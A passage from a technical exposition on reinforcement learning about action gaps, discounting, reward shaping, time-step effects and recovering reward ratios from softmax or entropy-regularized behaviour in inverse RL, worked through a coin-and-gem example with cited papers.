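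Later work has continued to revise the regret model. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the model requires people to know how the environment works, and proposes one between partial return and regret that uses a form of action value. Papers also differ in the policy they measure regret against. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses optimal advantages, as Knox and colleagues do, but points out that much recent work on preferences uses the policy that produced the behaviour. Readers therefore need to check which policy a paper means when it uses the word "regret".

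Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, take the second approach for the reasoning steps of language models. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue, so a more pessimistic expectation can reverse their preference between two steps. Their method improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and on human preference data, but it does not remove the ambiguity about rewards. They prove that a model's optimal policy, together with the reference model and the weight of the penalty for moving away from that reference model, determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. That function enters the reward as a potential-based shaping term, so even a perfect fit to the policy does not determine which steps are rewarding in themselves.

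## Discounting and the length of a time step

Shaping, rescaling and redistribution all keep the discount factor γ fixed. Changing γ alters the ratios of action gaps within a state, which shaping and rescaling never do. With the original rewards, walking to the corridor is worth 5γ, because the gem comes one step later, while the coin is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0 for any γ.

| γ | Q*(H, walk) | Walk − coin | (walk − leave) / (coin − leave), at H | (gem − leave at G) / (coin − leave at H) | Choice at H |
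|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | walk |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | walk |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | coin |

The ratio within the hub is the number of coins that a gem arriving one step later is worth to the agent. It falls as γ falls, and the agent switches to the coin when it drops below 1, so this ratio is the one to use for predicting what the agent will do at the hub. The ratio across the two states compares the value of each object at the moment the agent can take it, so the delay doesn't affect it and it is always 5. It measures how much the agent would value the gem relative to the coin if both were within reach.

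The gap stays at 5 as γ changes only because the gem and the coin give their rewards all at once. If the gem gave 2 immediately and 3 one step later, its gap at the corridor would be 2 + 3γ, which is 4.7 when γ is 0.9 and 3.5 when γ is 0.5.

### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

The shaping bonus has its own discount factor, and the cancellation works only if that factor equals the agent's. Suppose the designer computes the bonuses with a discount factor of 0.9 and the potentials of 2 and 10, but the agent discounts at 0.5. The shaped rewards are still 7 for walking, −2 for leaving the hub and −5 for the gem. Walking is now worth 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 4.5, so the gap between walking and leaving is 6.5. Without shaping, this agent's gap would be 2.5.

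To see where the extra 4 comes from, let g be the discount factor in the bonus and γ the agent's. On arriving at G, the agent gains g times the potential of G. One step later it loses that potential, discounted by γ. What remains is (g − γ)Φ(G) = 0.4 × 10 = 4. Over a whole run,

total bonus = −Φ(s₀) + (g − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The sum in brackets depends on the route, so the mismatch acts as an extra reward for visiting states with high potential and can reverse a choice. An agent with γ = 0.1 should take the coin, but with these bonuses its gap between walking and leaving is 0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.5, so it walks. Using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus, without the discount factor, sets g to 1. For the original agent, this raises the gap from 4.5 to 5.5.

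The gap between taking the gem and leaving the corridor is still 5, because both actions end the episode and terminal states have zero potential. An observer who checks only the last decision before an outcome can therefore easily miss the damage from a mismatch.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the corresponding result for agents that choose by a softmax over soft values. With the transitions and discount factor fixed, two rewards on states and actions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping that uses the agent's own discount factor.

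### Many discount factors fit the same advantages

Changing the discount factor alone changes the advantages, but changing the reward at the same time can put them back. To give the walk a value of 4.5 under another discount factor, one sets its immediate reward to 4.5 − 5γ and leaves the other rewards as they were. Every row below has the same optimal action values, and therefore the same optimal advantages, as the original problem:

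| γ | Reward for walking | Return from walking, then leaving | Return from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The agents in these rows behave identically but rank other policies differently. Taking the coin is better than walking and then leaving empty-handed when γ = 0.9, but worse when γ = 0.5. The performance difference lemma explains why. Leaving the corridor has an advantage of −5 in every row, but discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, 2.5 or 0 when it is measured from the hub. An observer therefore needs the discount factor as well as the advantages to rank policies. If someone removed the gem, the agents' behavior would differ too, because only the one with γ = 0.9 would take the coin.

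Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of rational preference. His example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff on a high, middle or low path, worth 50, 0 and 100 respectively. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns plausible values to routes that jump down, and shows that no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor below 1 fits all the values. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best policy make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20, which reverses their order. He proves that an MDP with a fixed discount factor can always match the values of optimal behaviour, but may give the wrong values for other behaviour.

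### What behaviour reveals about discounting

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how to infer people's payoffs from a series of choices, such as when to retire or replace a machine. Their models add a random taste for each option, which makes choices probabilistic, so how often people choose each option gives information about action gaps. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that an observer can fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random tastes and the payoffs of one reference action at almost any values, and exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions will then fit the data. In particular, an observer can't distinguish a person who plans ahead from one who ignores the future and has different payoffs, as Manski had pointed out in 1993. The last row of the table is an example.

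Magnac and Thesmar also show that assuming a final date or an option that ends the process doesn't help determine the discount factor. The coin-and-gem problem has both, and its discount factor is still undetermined.

An observer who has outside knowledge about rewards can determine γ. If the observer knows that walking gives the same reward as leaving the hub, and treats leaving as worth zero everywhere, then 4.5 − 5γ must be zero and γ is 0.9. Setting the reward for leaving to zero changes no advantage when γ is known, because it only picks a potential for each state, but it can bias the estimate when γ is unknown. Suppose the agent's true discount factor is 0.6 and the rewards in the corridor are 1 for leaving and 6 for the gem. Walking is then worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and the gap at the corridor is 6 − 1 = 5, so the observer would infer a discount factor of 3.6/5 = 0.72.

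A comparison between two hubs avoids this error. Suppose a second hub is the same except that it leads to a corridor where the gem pays 5 more. Walking is worth 3.6 at one hub and 6.6 at the other. Dividing the difference of 3 by 5 gives the correct 0.6, whatever the hubs' shared payoffs for walking and for leaving the corridors. Magnac and Thesmar prove a general version of this result. It requires two states in which an action has the same "current value". An action's current value is how much more it is worth to take that action now than the reference action, if in both cases the agent takes the reference action next and behaves optimally afterwards.

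Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, object that this condition is hard to check because a current value mixes immediate payoffs with later ones. They instead assume that two immediate payoffs are equal, which is what applied researchers usually have in mind. If values near 1 are excluded, this weaker assumption narrows the discount factor to a finite set, but not always to a single number. More than one discount factor can fit, just as an investment can have two internal rates of return. For example, if walking brought a reward of 5 one step later and −5 the step after that, it would be worth 5γ − 5γ², which equals 1.2 at both γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6.

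*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses restrictions on the shape of payoffs to infer the discount factor. An equality, such as costs doubling when all prices double, gives a polynomial equation in the discount factor, which typically leaves a few candidates or just one. An inequality, such as profit rising with the market price, gives a range. In the example, an observer who knew only that walking is no more pleasant than leaving would have 4.5 − 5γ ≤ 0, so γ would be at least 0.9. The method doesn't require a reference action with a known payoff. In a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market, it recovers the true discount factor of 0.95 even when the data cannot separate the firms' fixed costs, entry costs and scrap values.

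Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where corn followed corn about 40 percent of the time, they assumed only that the payoff rises with market profitability. This restricted the annual discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, which here would have led researchers to attribute some of the farmers' impatience to their payoffs.

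Developers normally choose a trained agent's discount factor, so an observer with the training configuration can look it up. The identification problem returns when the observer has only the agent's behaviour.

### Why gaps shrink with the time step

A robot's controller might choose an action ten or a thousand times a second. The more often it chooses, the less each choice matters, because the next one can soon correct it. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that action gaps shrink in proportion to the time step.

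Their argument starts by putting rewards and discounting on a common clock. If γ is the discount factor per unit of time and δ is the length of a step, the discount factor per step is γ^δ and the reward per step is rδ, where r is the reward per unit of time. Suppose the agent takes action a for one step and then follows its policy:

1. It collects r(s,a)δ during the step.
2. The state moves by F(s,a)δ, where F is the speed and direction of movement under a. The value of the state therefore changes by about ∇V(s)·F(s,a)δ, where ∇V measures how steeply the value changes from place to place.
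3. Discounting multiplies the later value by γ^δ, which is about 1 − ρδ, with ρ = −ln γ.

Adding these up and dropping terms in δ² and beyond gives

Q(s,a) − V(s) ≈ δ[r(s,a) + ∇V(s)·F(s,a) − ρV(s)]

Every term that depends on the action is multiplied by δ, so as δ approaches zero, all the action values in a state converge to the state value, and the critic's table no longer shows which action is best. The expression in brackets, which is the advantage per unit of time, or advantage rate, does not shrink. Dividing the ordinary advantage by δ recovers it, as Baird proposed in 1993. Some later papers, including *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026), call the rate the advantage, so a reader should check whether a reported advantage is per step or per unit of time.

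Suppose the agent at the hub can wait, as in an earlier variant, or step backwards, and that it chooses an action every δ units of time. The walk to the corridor still takes one unit. Waiting for one step delays the gem by δ, and stepping backwards delays it by 2δ because the agent has to cover the same ground again.

| δ | Walk − wait | Walk − back | Ratio of the two | (walk − wait) / δ | Walk − coin |
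|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.855 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0472 | 0.0938 | 1.99 | 0.472 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0047 | 0.0095 | 2.00 | 0.474 | 3.5 |

The gaps for waiting and stepping back shrink about tenfold from row to row, but their ratio settles at 2. The coin's gap does not shrink, because taking the coin ends the episode however short the step is. Taking the coin therefore violates the derivation's assumption that an action moves the state only a little in a short time.

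Small gaps also leave less room for error. With δ = 0.01, errors of 0.0024 in the critic's estimates are enough to make waiting look as good as walking. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard methods, deep Q-learning and a related method for continuous actions, collapsed when the time step was shortened. Their own method, Deep Advantage Updating, learns the state value and the advantage rate as separate outputs and was much more robust. They had to force the advantage rate of the policy's own action to be zero. Otherwise the learner could add any number to all the rates in a state and subtract δ times that number from the state value without changing its predictions.

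### Rescaled advantages when outcomes are noisy

Dividing by δ restores the size of the gap but also magnifies the noise. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied agents that estimate the whole distribution of possible returns. They proved that, under smoothness conditions, the distance between the distributions for two actions shrinks at least as fast as √δ. In some problems it shrinks at exactly that rate, which is slower than the gap between average returns shrinks.

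One of their simulations shows why. An agent has ten units of time, and its reward rate is its position on a line. It can stand still or drift upwards at a speed of 10 with random jitter. Drifting for one step of length δ and then standing still raises its position by about 10δ for the remaining time, and so its return by about 100δ. The jitter's standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so with jitter of unit variance the standard deviation of the return is about 10√δ.

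| δ | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Both divided by δ | Both divided by √δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 and 100 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 and 1,000 | 1 and 10 |

No single divisor keeps both the mean and the spread stable as δ shrinks. Dividing by δ keeps the mean at 100 but lets the spread grow without limit. If we divide by √δ instead, the spread stays fixed and the mean still shrinks, though more slowly than it would without any division.

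Wiltzer and colleagues then compared five learning methods on simulated option trading, using price models for ten stocks and ten random seeds. They used separate data to set up training and evaluation. A method that divided by √δ did best at all but the two lowest trading frequencies, where it came close to the best. Three methods that estimated the fully rescaled advantage, including Deep Advantage Updating, performed almost identically to one another and less reliably than the √δ method. Wiltzer and colleagues suggest that the tested frequencies were low enough that the methods could still learn the shrinking means, so the ranking might not hold at much higher frequencies.

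Later work has looked for a critic that needs no separate state value. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) divides the advantage by one minus the per-step discount factor and adds the state value back. For waiting at the hub this gives 4.5 − 0.45/0.1 = 0, which is also the value of waiting forever, and the result is the same for every δ. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, build a learning algorithm on this quantity and prove a bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one. In this bound, a shorter step approximates continuous time better but can increase the statistical error when the amount of data is fixed. A shorter step therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better policy or more accurate gaps.

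### Comparing agents that decide at different rates

Suppose one agent decides once per unit of time and another decides ten times, and their gaps between walking and waiting are 0.45 and 0.047. The second agent's gap is smaller because it measures the value lost to a delay one tenth as long, not because the agent values the gem less. Dividing each gap by the time step gives 0.45 and 0.47, which are close but not equal because discounting also applies within a step.

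An exact comparison covers the same length of time for both agents. The faster agent makes ten decisions to wait one full unit, and the discounted sum of the advantages of those decisions is −0.45, the same as the slower agent's single advantage. These sums don't vanish as steps get shorter, because the number of decisions grows as fast as each gap shrinks. However, *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that they become harder to estimate, since a learner has to detect a weaker signal while errors spread through more decisions.

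The ratio between two action gaps stays roughly the same when the time step δ changes, provided both actions have effects proportional to how long they last, as waiting and stepping back do. The ratio can change a lot if one of the actions is a single irreversible event, as with the coin. The gap for waiting is 13 percent of the coin's gap when δ is 1, but only 0.1 percent when δ is 0.01. Dividing the gaps by δ doesn't fix this, because at δ = 0.01 it would turn the coin's gap of 3.5 into 350.

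Ratios also don't carry over if the developers shortened the step without adjusting the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, rewards more than about ten steps away count for little, however short the steps are. At δ = 0.1, the walk to the corridor takes ten steps and is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74. At δ = 0.05, it takes twenty steps and is worth 0.61, so the agent takes the coin. The two agents have the same rewards and discount factor in their configuration files, but they discount a minute of real time differently. The discount factor in a shaping bonus needs the same adjustment, or changing the step length will create the mismatch described earlier.

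## Recovering the size of a gap from behaviour

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. At the hub, the agent walks because walking is worth 4.5 and the coin is worth 1. If the coin were worth 4, the agent would still walk, but the gap ratio, (walk − leave) / (coin − leave), would fall from 4.5 to 1.125. So although gap ratios don't depend on the potential or the unit of reward, someone who can only watch the agent, and can't read its critic, may be unable to find them.

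### What the best policy leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much optimal behaviour leaves open. By their Theorem 3.2, the set of optimal policies determines the reward only up to "optimality-preserving transformations". A new reward R₂ comes from such a transformation if some function Ψ of the state satisfies, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal state value under the new reward: no action is worth more than Ψ(s), and the old best actions are worth exactly that much.

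We can therefore build every reward with the same optimal policies. We choose any Ψ that is zero at terminal states, set the reward of each optimal action in state s so that its value is Ψ(s), and give every other action any lower value. With Ψ(H) = 4.5 and Ψ(G) = 5, walking still gives 0 and the gem still gives 5. But the coin and leaving the hub can each give anything below 4.5, and leaving the corridor can give anything below 5. A reward of −100 for the coin would fit, so the observer doesn't even know whether the agent prefers the coin to nothing.

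An optimality-preserving transformation has to preserve only the signs of the gaps between the best action and the others. Such transformations are a much wider class than potential-based shaping, which also preserves the sizes of the gaps.

The theorem also assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. An observer who sees only the agent's runs also cannot tell what it would do in states it never visits. If the coin were worth 6, for example, the agent would never enter the corridor, and the observer could infer only that the rewards there make walking worth less than 6.

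The missing information is how the agent would rank suboptimal policies. In the original problem, taking the coin returns 1, and walking but taking the gem only half the time returns 2.25. If the coin is worth 4, the order of these two policies reverses. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, rescaling and redistribution. None of these changes a gap ratio, so a complete ranking would be enough to determine the gap ratios. An agent that can always follow its favourite policy never reveals the rest of its ranking, but an experimenter can learn more of it by changing the available options.

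### Choice under risk

Suppose walking reaches the corridor with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Walking is then worth 4.5p, so an optimal agent walks if p is above 1/4.5, or about 0.22, and takes the coin, worth 1, if p is below that. If the coin were worth 4, the switch would come at 4/4.5, or about 0.89. Agents facing these two coin values both walk when the path is reliable, but when p is between 0.22 and 0.89, the first walks and the second takes the coin.

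In general, if an agent is indifferent between action b and a gamble that gives action a with probability p and action c otherwise, then

p = (Q(b) − Q(c)) / (Q(a) − Q(c)),

which is one over the gap ratio. This puts into practice the earlier theorem on lotteries, Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues.

Each choice still gives only a sign, but the experimenter can choose p so that each choice halves the remaining range. The agent walks at p = 0.5 and 0.25, takes the coin at 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.219, and walks at 0.234. These six choices narrow the gap ratio to between 4.27 and 4.57.

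This works only if the agent takes p into account. An agent whose policy was frozen after training on the reliable path would keep walking whatever the value of p. The experimenter therefore has to retrain the agent for each value of p, or train it from the start on paths whose reliability it can observe.

Failing must also be worth the same as leaving. If the agent got −1 for failing, it would be indifferent at p = 2/5.5, or 0.36, and the ratio would appear to be 2.75. We can't rule this out from behaviour on the reliable path, because walking never fails there. Finally, the agent must care only about its average return. A risk-averse agent would switch at a higher p and seem to value the gem less than it does.

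### Noisy choice

An agent that sometimes takes a worse action can reveal more about its values than one that never does. Skalse and colleagues point this out for people who compare pairs of runs. If people always choose the better run, their comparisons give only the order of the runs. If they sometimes choose the worse one, and do so less often when the difference is large, the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the difference is.

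For an agent, the usual model of such mistakes is a softmax policy over the optimal action values:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all actions in s. Take the logarithm for two actions and subtract, and Z(s) cancels just as a potential does:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b. Dividing it by β gives the action gap, and dividing one log-odds by another gives a gap ratio.

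With β = 1, the agent at the hub walks 96.0 percent of the time, takes the coin 2.9 percent of the time and leaves 1.1 percent of the time. The log-odds relative to leaving are 4.5 for walking and 1 for taking the coin, so their ratio is 4.5. If the coin were worth 4, the agent would take it 37 percent of the time.

An observer who knows β can recover all the optimal advantages, because the most frequent action in each state has an advantage of zero and the log-odds give the rest. Skalse and colleagues conclude in Theorem 3.3 that a softmax policy with known β determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. In practice β is often unknown. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that an observer can identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from choices, since doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy. The ratio of two gaps can still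 be recovered, because it doesn't depend on that scale.

β cancels from a ratio of two gaps in the same state, even if it differs from state to state. A ratio of gaps from two different states is only valid if β is the same in both. If β were 1 at the hub and 0.5 in the corridor, the log-odds of the gem against leaving would be 2.5, and the gem would appear to be worth two and a half coins instead of five.

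The observer also needs enough data on the rare actions. In 1,000 visits to the hub with β = 1, the agent takes the coin about 29 times and leaves about 11 times. The standard error of the log-odds between these two actions is then about 0.36, for a true value of 1. A noisier agent takes both actions more often, but the log-odds between them are smaller. With β = 0.2, the standard error is 0.09 for a true value of 0.2, which is a larger error relative to the true value. At β = 2, the observer would expect about one coin and no departures in 1,000 visits. If the observer can read the action probabilities from the policy itself, this problem disappears.

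### When the agent gets a reward for randomness

Many algorithms instead produce a softmax policy by rewarding the agent for choosing randomly. The agent maximises its return plus an entropy reward at every step, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its choice. Entropy, −Σ π log π, is highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting softmax uses "soft" action values, which include the entropy rewards the agent expects to collect later.

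The corridor shows where these values come from. If the agent takes the gem with probability q, it gets

5q − (1/β)[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = 5β, so the log-odds in the corridor are the same as before. Putting this q back into the expression gives the soft value of the corridor:

V_soft(G) = (1/β) ln(e^(5β) + 1)

Walking is worth 0.9 times as much as the corridor. If the agent gets nothing after the episode ends, the coin is still worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. At β = 1, the corridor is worth 5.007 and walking is worth 4.51. At β = 0.2, the corridor is worth 6.57 and walking is worth 5.91.

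| Policy | β | Walk | Coin | Leave | Ratio of log-odds, walk to coin, against leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over ordinary Q* | 1 | 96.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| Softmax over ordinary Q* | 0.2 | 52.5% | 26.1% | 21.4% | 4.5 |
| Optimal with entropy reward | 1 | 96.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| Optimal with entropy reward | 0.2 | 59.5% | 22.3% | 18.2% | 5.91 |

Of the corridor's value of 6.57 at β = 0.2, 3.66 is expected reward from the gem, which the agent takes 73 percent of the time. The other 2.91 is entropy reward, which arises because walking leads to one more choice, while taking the coin does not. Pitis interprets the entropy reward as an option premium, the extra value of being able to choose an outcome rather than having the same outcome imposed at random.

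Rescaling the task's rewards also changes this ratio, because it doesn't rescale the entropy reward. Dividing all the task's rewards by five while keeping β at 1 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.2, and raises the ratio from 4.51 to 5.91.

An observer who assumes the wrong kind of softmax will misread the rewards. Suppose the agent is the one in the last row, but the observer thinks it follows a softmax over ordinary values. From the log-odds in the corridor, the observer infers that the gem gives 5, which accounts for 4.5 of the value of walking. To explain the remaining 1.41, the observer must conclude that the agent likes entering the corridor for its own sake. The agent's behaviour can't show which model is right, because by Theorem 3.3 both leave the same freedom in the reward, and each can fit the choices exactly. An observer who knew that walking gives no reward could tell the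 two models apart.

The lottery test has the same problem, because it also measures the soft gap. At β = 0.2, this agent walks as often as it takes the coin when p = 1/5.91, or about 0.17.

How terminal states are modelled also affects the recovered gaps. Skalse and colleagues treat a terminal state as one where the agent stays forever. If the agent still had two actions there, it could collect entropy reward by choosing between them at random, which would give every terminal state a soft value of 6.93 at β = 1. The gap ratio would then be 3.88 instead of 4.51, because taking the coin and leaving each reach the end one step sooner. A step penalty distorts gaps in the same way.

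### From choices to rewards

Economists have been inverting choice probabilities since Hotz and Miller's 1993 work. They use models with no entropy reward and attribute random choices to the random tastes mentioned earlier, which they can't see. Kang shows that if these tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the one with an entropy reward. Data on states and choices can't distinguish the two models, so a soft gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agent likes randomness.

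Before Hotz and Miller, an economist had to guess a set of payoffs, solve the whole decision problem, compare the predicted choices with the data and start again. Hotz and Miller instead read the gaps directly from the frequencies. Kang explains how to get from there to the rewards, given the discount factor and one action in each state whose reward is known. Suppose the observer knows that leaving gives 0, and watches the entropy-rewarded agent with β = 1:

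1. The log-odds against leaving are 4.506 for walking, 1 for the coin and 5 for the gem. These are the soft gaps.
2. The agent leaves the corridor 0.67 percent of the time. Since leaving is worth 0, the soft value of the corridor is −ln(0.0067), or 5.007. The less often the agent gives up a state for nothing, the more that state is worth.
3. The reward for walking is its value minus the discounted value of the corridor: 4.506 − 0.9 × 5.007 = 0.

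According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), this approach later let economists estimate models of competing firms that were much more complex than the ones they could usually solve.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, and recent work in the field uses the same idea. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that if an agent is optimal with an entropy reward, the logarithm of its action probabilities is a reward function that explains its behaviour perfectly. This reward function is a shaped version of the true reward (in units where β = 1), with a potential that makes every state worth zero. Any two policies therefore differ in return by the same amount under both rewards, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay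 fixed.

This gives an observer a way to get ordinary gaps from an entropy-rewarded agent. At β = 0.2, the log-odds of walking against leaving, divided by β, are 5.91. The plan of walking and then taking the gem also includes a choice in the corridor, where the agent takes the gem with a probability of 0.731. Adding that choice's log-probability, discounted and divided by β, gives

5.91 + 0.9 × ln(0.731)/0.2 = 5.91 − 1.41 = 4.5

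The gap between the coin and leaving is 1, so the ratio is again 4.5. The log-probability of an action, divided by β, is its soft advantage. A single soft advantage includes entropy rewards, and summing soft advantages along a plan removes them. To do this, the observer has to know which plan to sum along and what the discount factor is.

The estimates improve with data at the usual statistical rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of observed runs, so four times as many runs halve the error. Their measure of error gives little weight to features that behaviour barely reveals. The result holds even if the agent doesn't fit the model, but the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights, which need not describe the agent's actual goals.

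Robots often have too many possible actions for us to count how often they take each one. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To do this, it learns the direction in which an action becomes more probable. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an agent that is optimal with an entropy reward, this direction is the slope of the soft action value, up to a constant factor. Adding up the slope along a path from one action to another gives the gap between their values. If the path starts from an arbitrary action, the sum gives the action value plus an unknown constant for each state.

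Ji and colleagues describe this constant as a fundamental limit of learning from demonstrations. Like a potential, it cancels from every gap. The slopes must be consistent, but an ordinary network can learn slopes that add up to different totals along different paths, so that the agent seems to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Ji and colleagues prevent this by training the network to output a single number for each action and computing the slopes from that. They also prove that if the slope of the log-probability is never wrong by more than η, the error in the difference between two actions is at most η times the distance between them, which makes gaps between similar actions the most reliable.

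For language models tuned on human preferences with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the log-odds need a correction. According to Pitis, the log-odds of two responses are β times their gap plus their log-odds under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives response A nine times as often as response B, and the tuned model gives them equally often. Subtracting the reference log-odds of ln 9 from the tuned model's log-odds of zero leaves about −2.2, so the tuning favoured B, even though the raw log-odds suggest indifference. The correction is exact only if training reached its optimum.

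### Do trained policies follow the softmax rule?

A good fit to the data isn't evidence for the softmax assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward when an entropy reward is added. For example, an ε-greedy agent that chooses at random at the hub 10 percent of the time might walk 93.3 percent of the time, take the coin 3.3 percent of the time, and leave 3.3 percent of the time. The log-odds between the coin and leaving are zero, so an observer who assumed a softmax would conclude that the coin is worth nothing, but the frequencies would be the same if the coin were worth 4.

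The assumption is most plausible for algorithms that include an entropy reward in their objective, such as soft actor-critic, once they have finished learning. It is much less plausible for a network that merely has a softmax as its last layer, because the softmax turns a score for each action into a probability, but those scores need not be proportional to action values.

Under plain gradient ascent on expected return, the ratio of log-odds can stop matching the ratio of value gaps. Each update changes an action's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random at the hub and always takes the gem in the corridor. After the first small update, the scores are proportional to the advantages, so the log-odds of walking against leaving are 4.5 times the log-odds of taking the coin against leaving. With further training, the log-odds of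 walking against leaving grow without limit, because the best policy under this objective always walks. The log-odds of the coin against leaving approach ln(4.5/3.5), or about 0.25, because the agent soon takes both actions too rarely to learn more about the difference between them. The ratio of log-odds therefore grows without limit, although the values never change.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models an agent that is still learning as a softmax over its current value estimates, so early log-odds reflect its estimates at that time. The inverse temperature may also rise as the agent explores less. An observer who pools early and late data then gets the wrong ratio, even if the value estimates were right throughout. If half the visits to the hub come from a softmax with β = 0.2 and half from one with β = 1, the pooled frequencies give a ratio of 7.4, though each half alone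 gives 4.5.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slight mismatch between the assumed model and the real behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. When the observer wants only ratios, a wrong discount factor does more harm than a wrong value of β, which acts like a change of unit.

In a softmax, the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between them, whatever other actions are available. Pitis suggests testing this by adding or removing a third action and checking whether the log-odds between the first two change. This reliance on the gap alone nearly forces the exponential form. The odds of walking against the coin, times the odds of the coin against leaving, must equal the odds of walking against leaving. The corresponding gaps are 3.5, 1 and 4.5, so adding gaps must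 multiply odds. Among rules that favour better actions, only an exponential does this for all gaps. With just two actions, any increasing function would do.

The ε-greedy agent fails, because its log-odds of walking against leaving fall from 3.33 to 2.94 without the coin. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest value, can fail too. In an example from Pitis, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability and action b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. The agent picks a three times as often as b. When it can also choose an action that is certainly worth 3, it picks a only twice as often as b, although its beliefs about a and b have not changed. Sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax, gives some actions a probability of exactly zero, which makes their log-odds infinite.

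The test is informative only if the agent itself responds to the change, so the experimenter has to remove the action from the environment and let the agent adapt. Deleting one output of a network and rescaling the remaining probabilities leaves their ratios the same, whatever the scores mean.

Even when a policy passes, an observer who groups actions differently from the agent can measure the gaps wrongly. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent. Likewise, if the hub had two identical coins, an agent with β = 1 would be twice as likely to take a coin as to take either particular one. An observer who counted both as "the coin" would measure the gap between taking the coin and leaving as 1.69 instead of 1, and the gap ratio as 2.66 instead of 4.5.

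## When a ratio of action gaps is an exchange rate

An observer who has the right gaps at the hub, whether from a critic or from the agent's choices, can divide one by another and get 4.5. It is tempting to conclude that the agent treats a gem as worth four and a half coins. That would be an exchange rate: the number of units of one outcome that the agent treats as worth one unit of another. The inference needs six premises:

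1. Both gaps come from the same agent, MDP, discount factor and continuation policy.
2. Both gaps compare an action with a reference action that brings neither outcome.
3. Each action differs from the reference action in one outcome only.
4. Outcomes add up, and each further unit is worth as much as the first.
5. The agent maximises expected return and has no separate attitude to risk.
6. The gap in the denominator is clearly different from zero.

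The coin-and-gem problem satisfies all six conditions if leaving is the reference action and "a gem" means a gem one step away. A small change to the problem can break any one of them, and some of these failures are easy to fix.

### Gaps as weighted counts

Suppose that every reward is a weighted sum of outcomes. If φᵢ is the number of units of outcome i that a move brings, and wᵢ is the weight of that outcome, then

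R(s,a,s') = w₁φ₁(s,a,s') + w₂φ₂(s,a,s') + …

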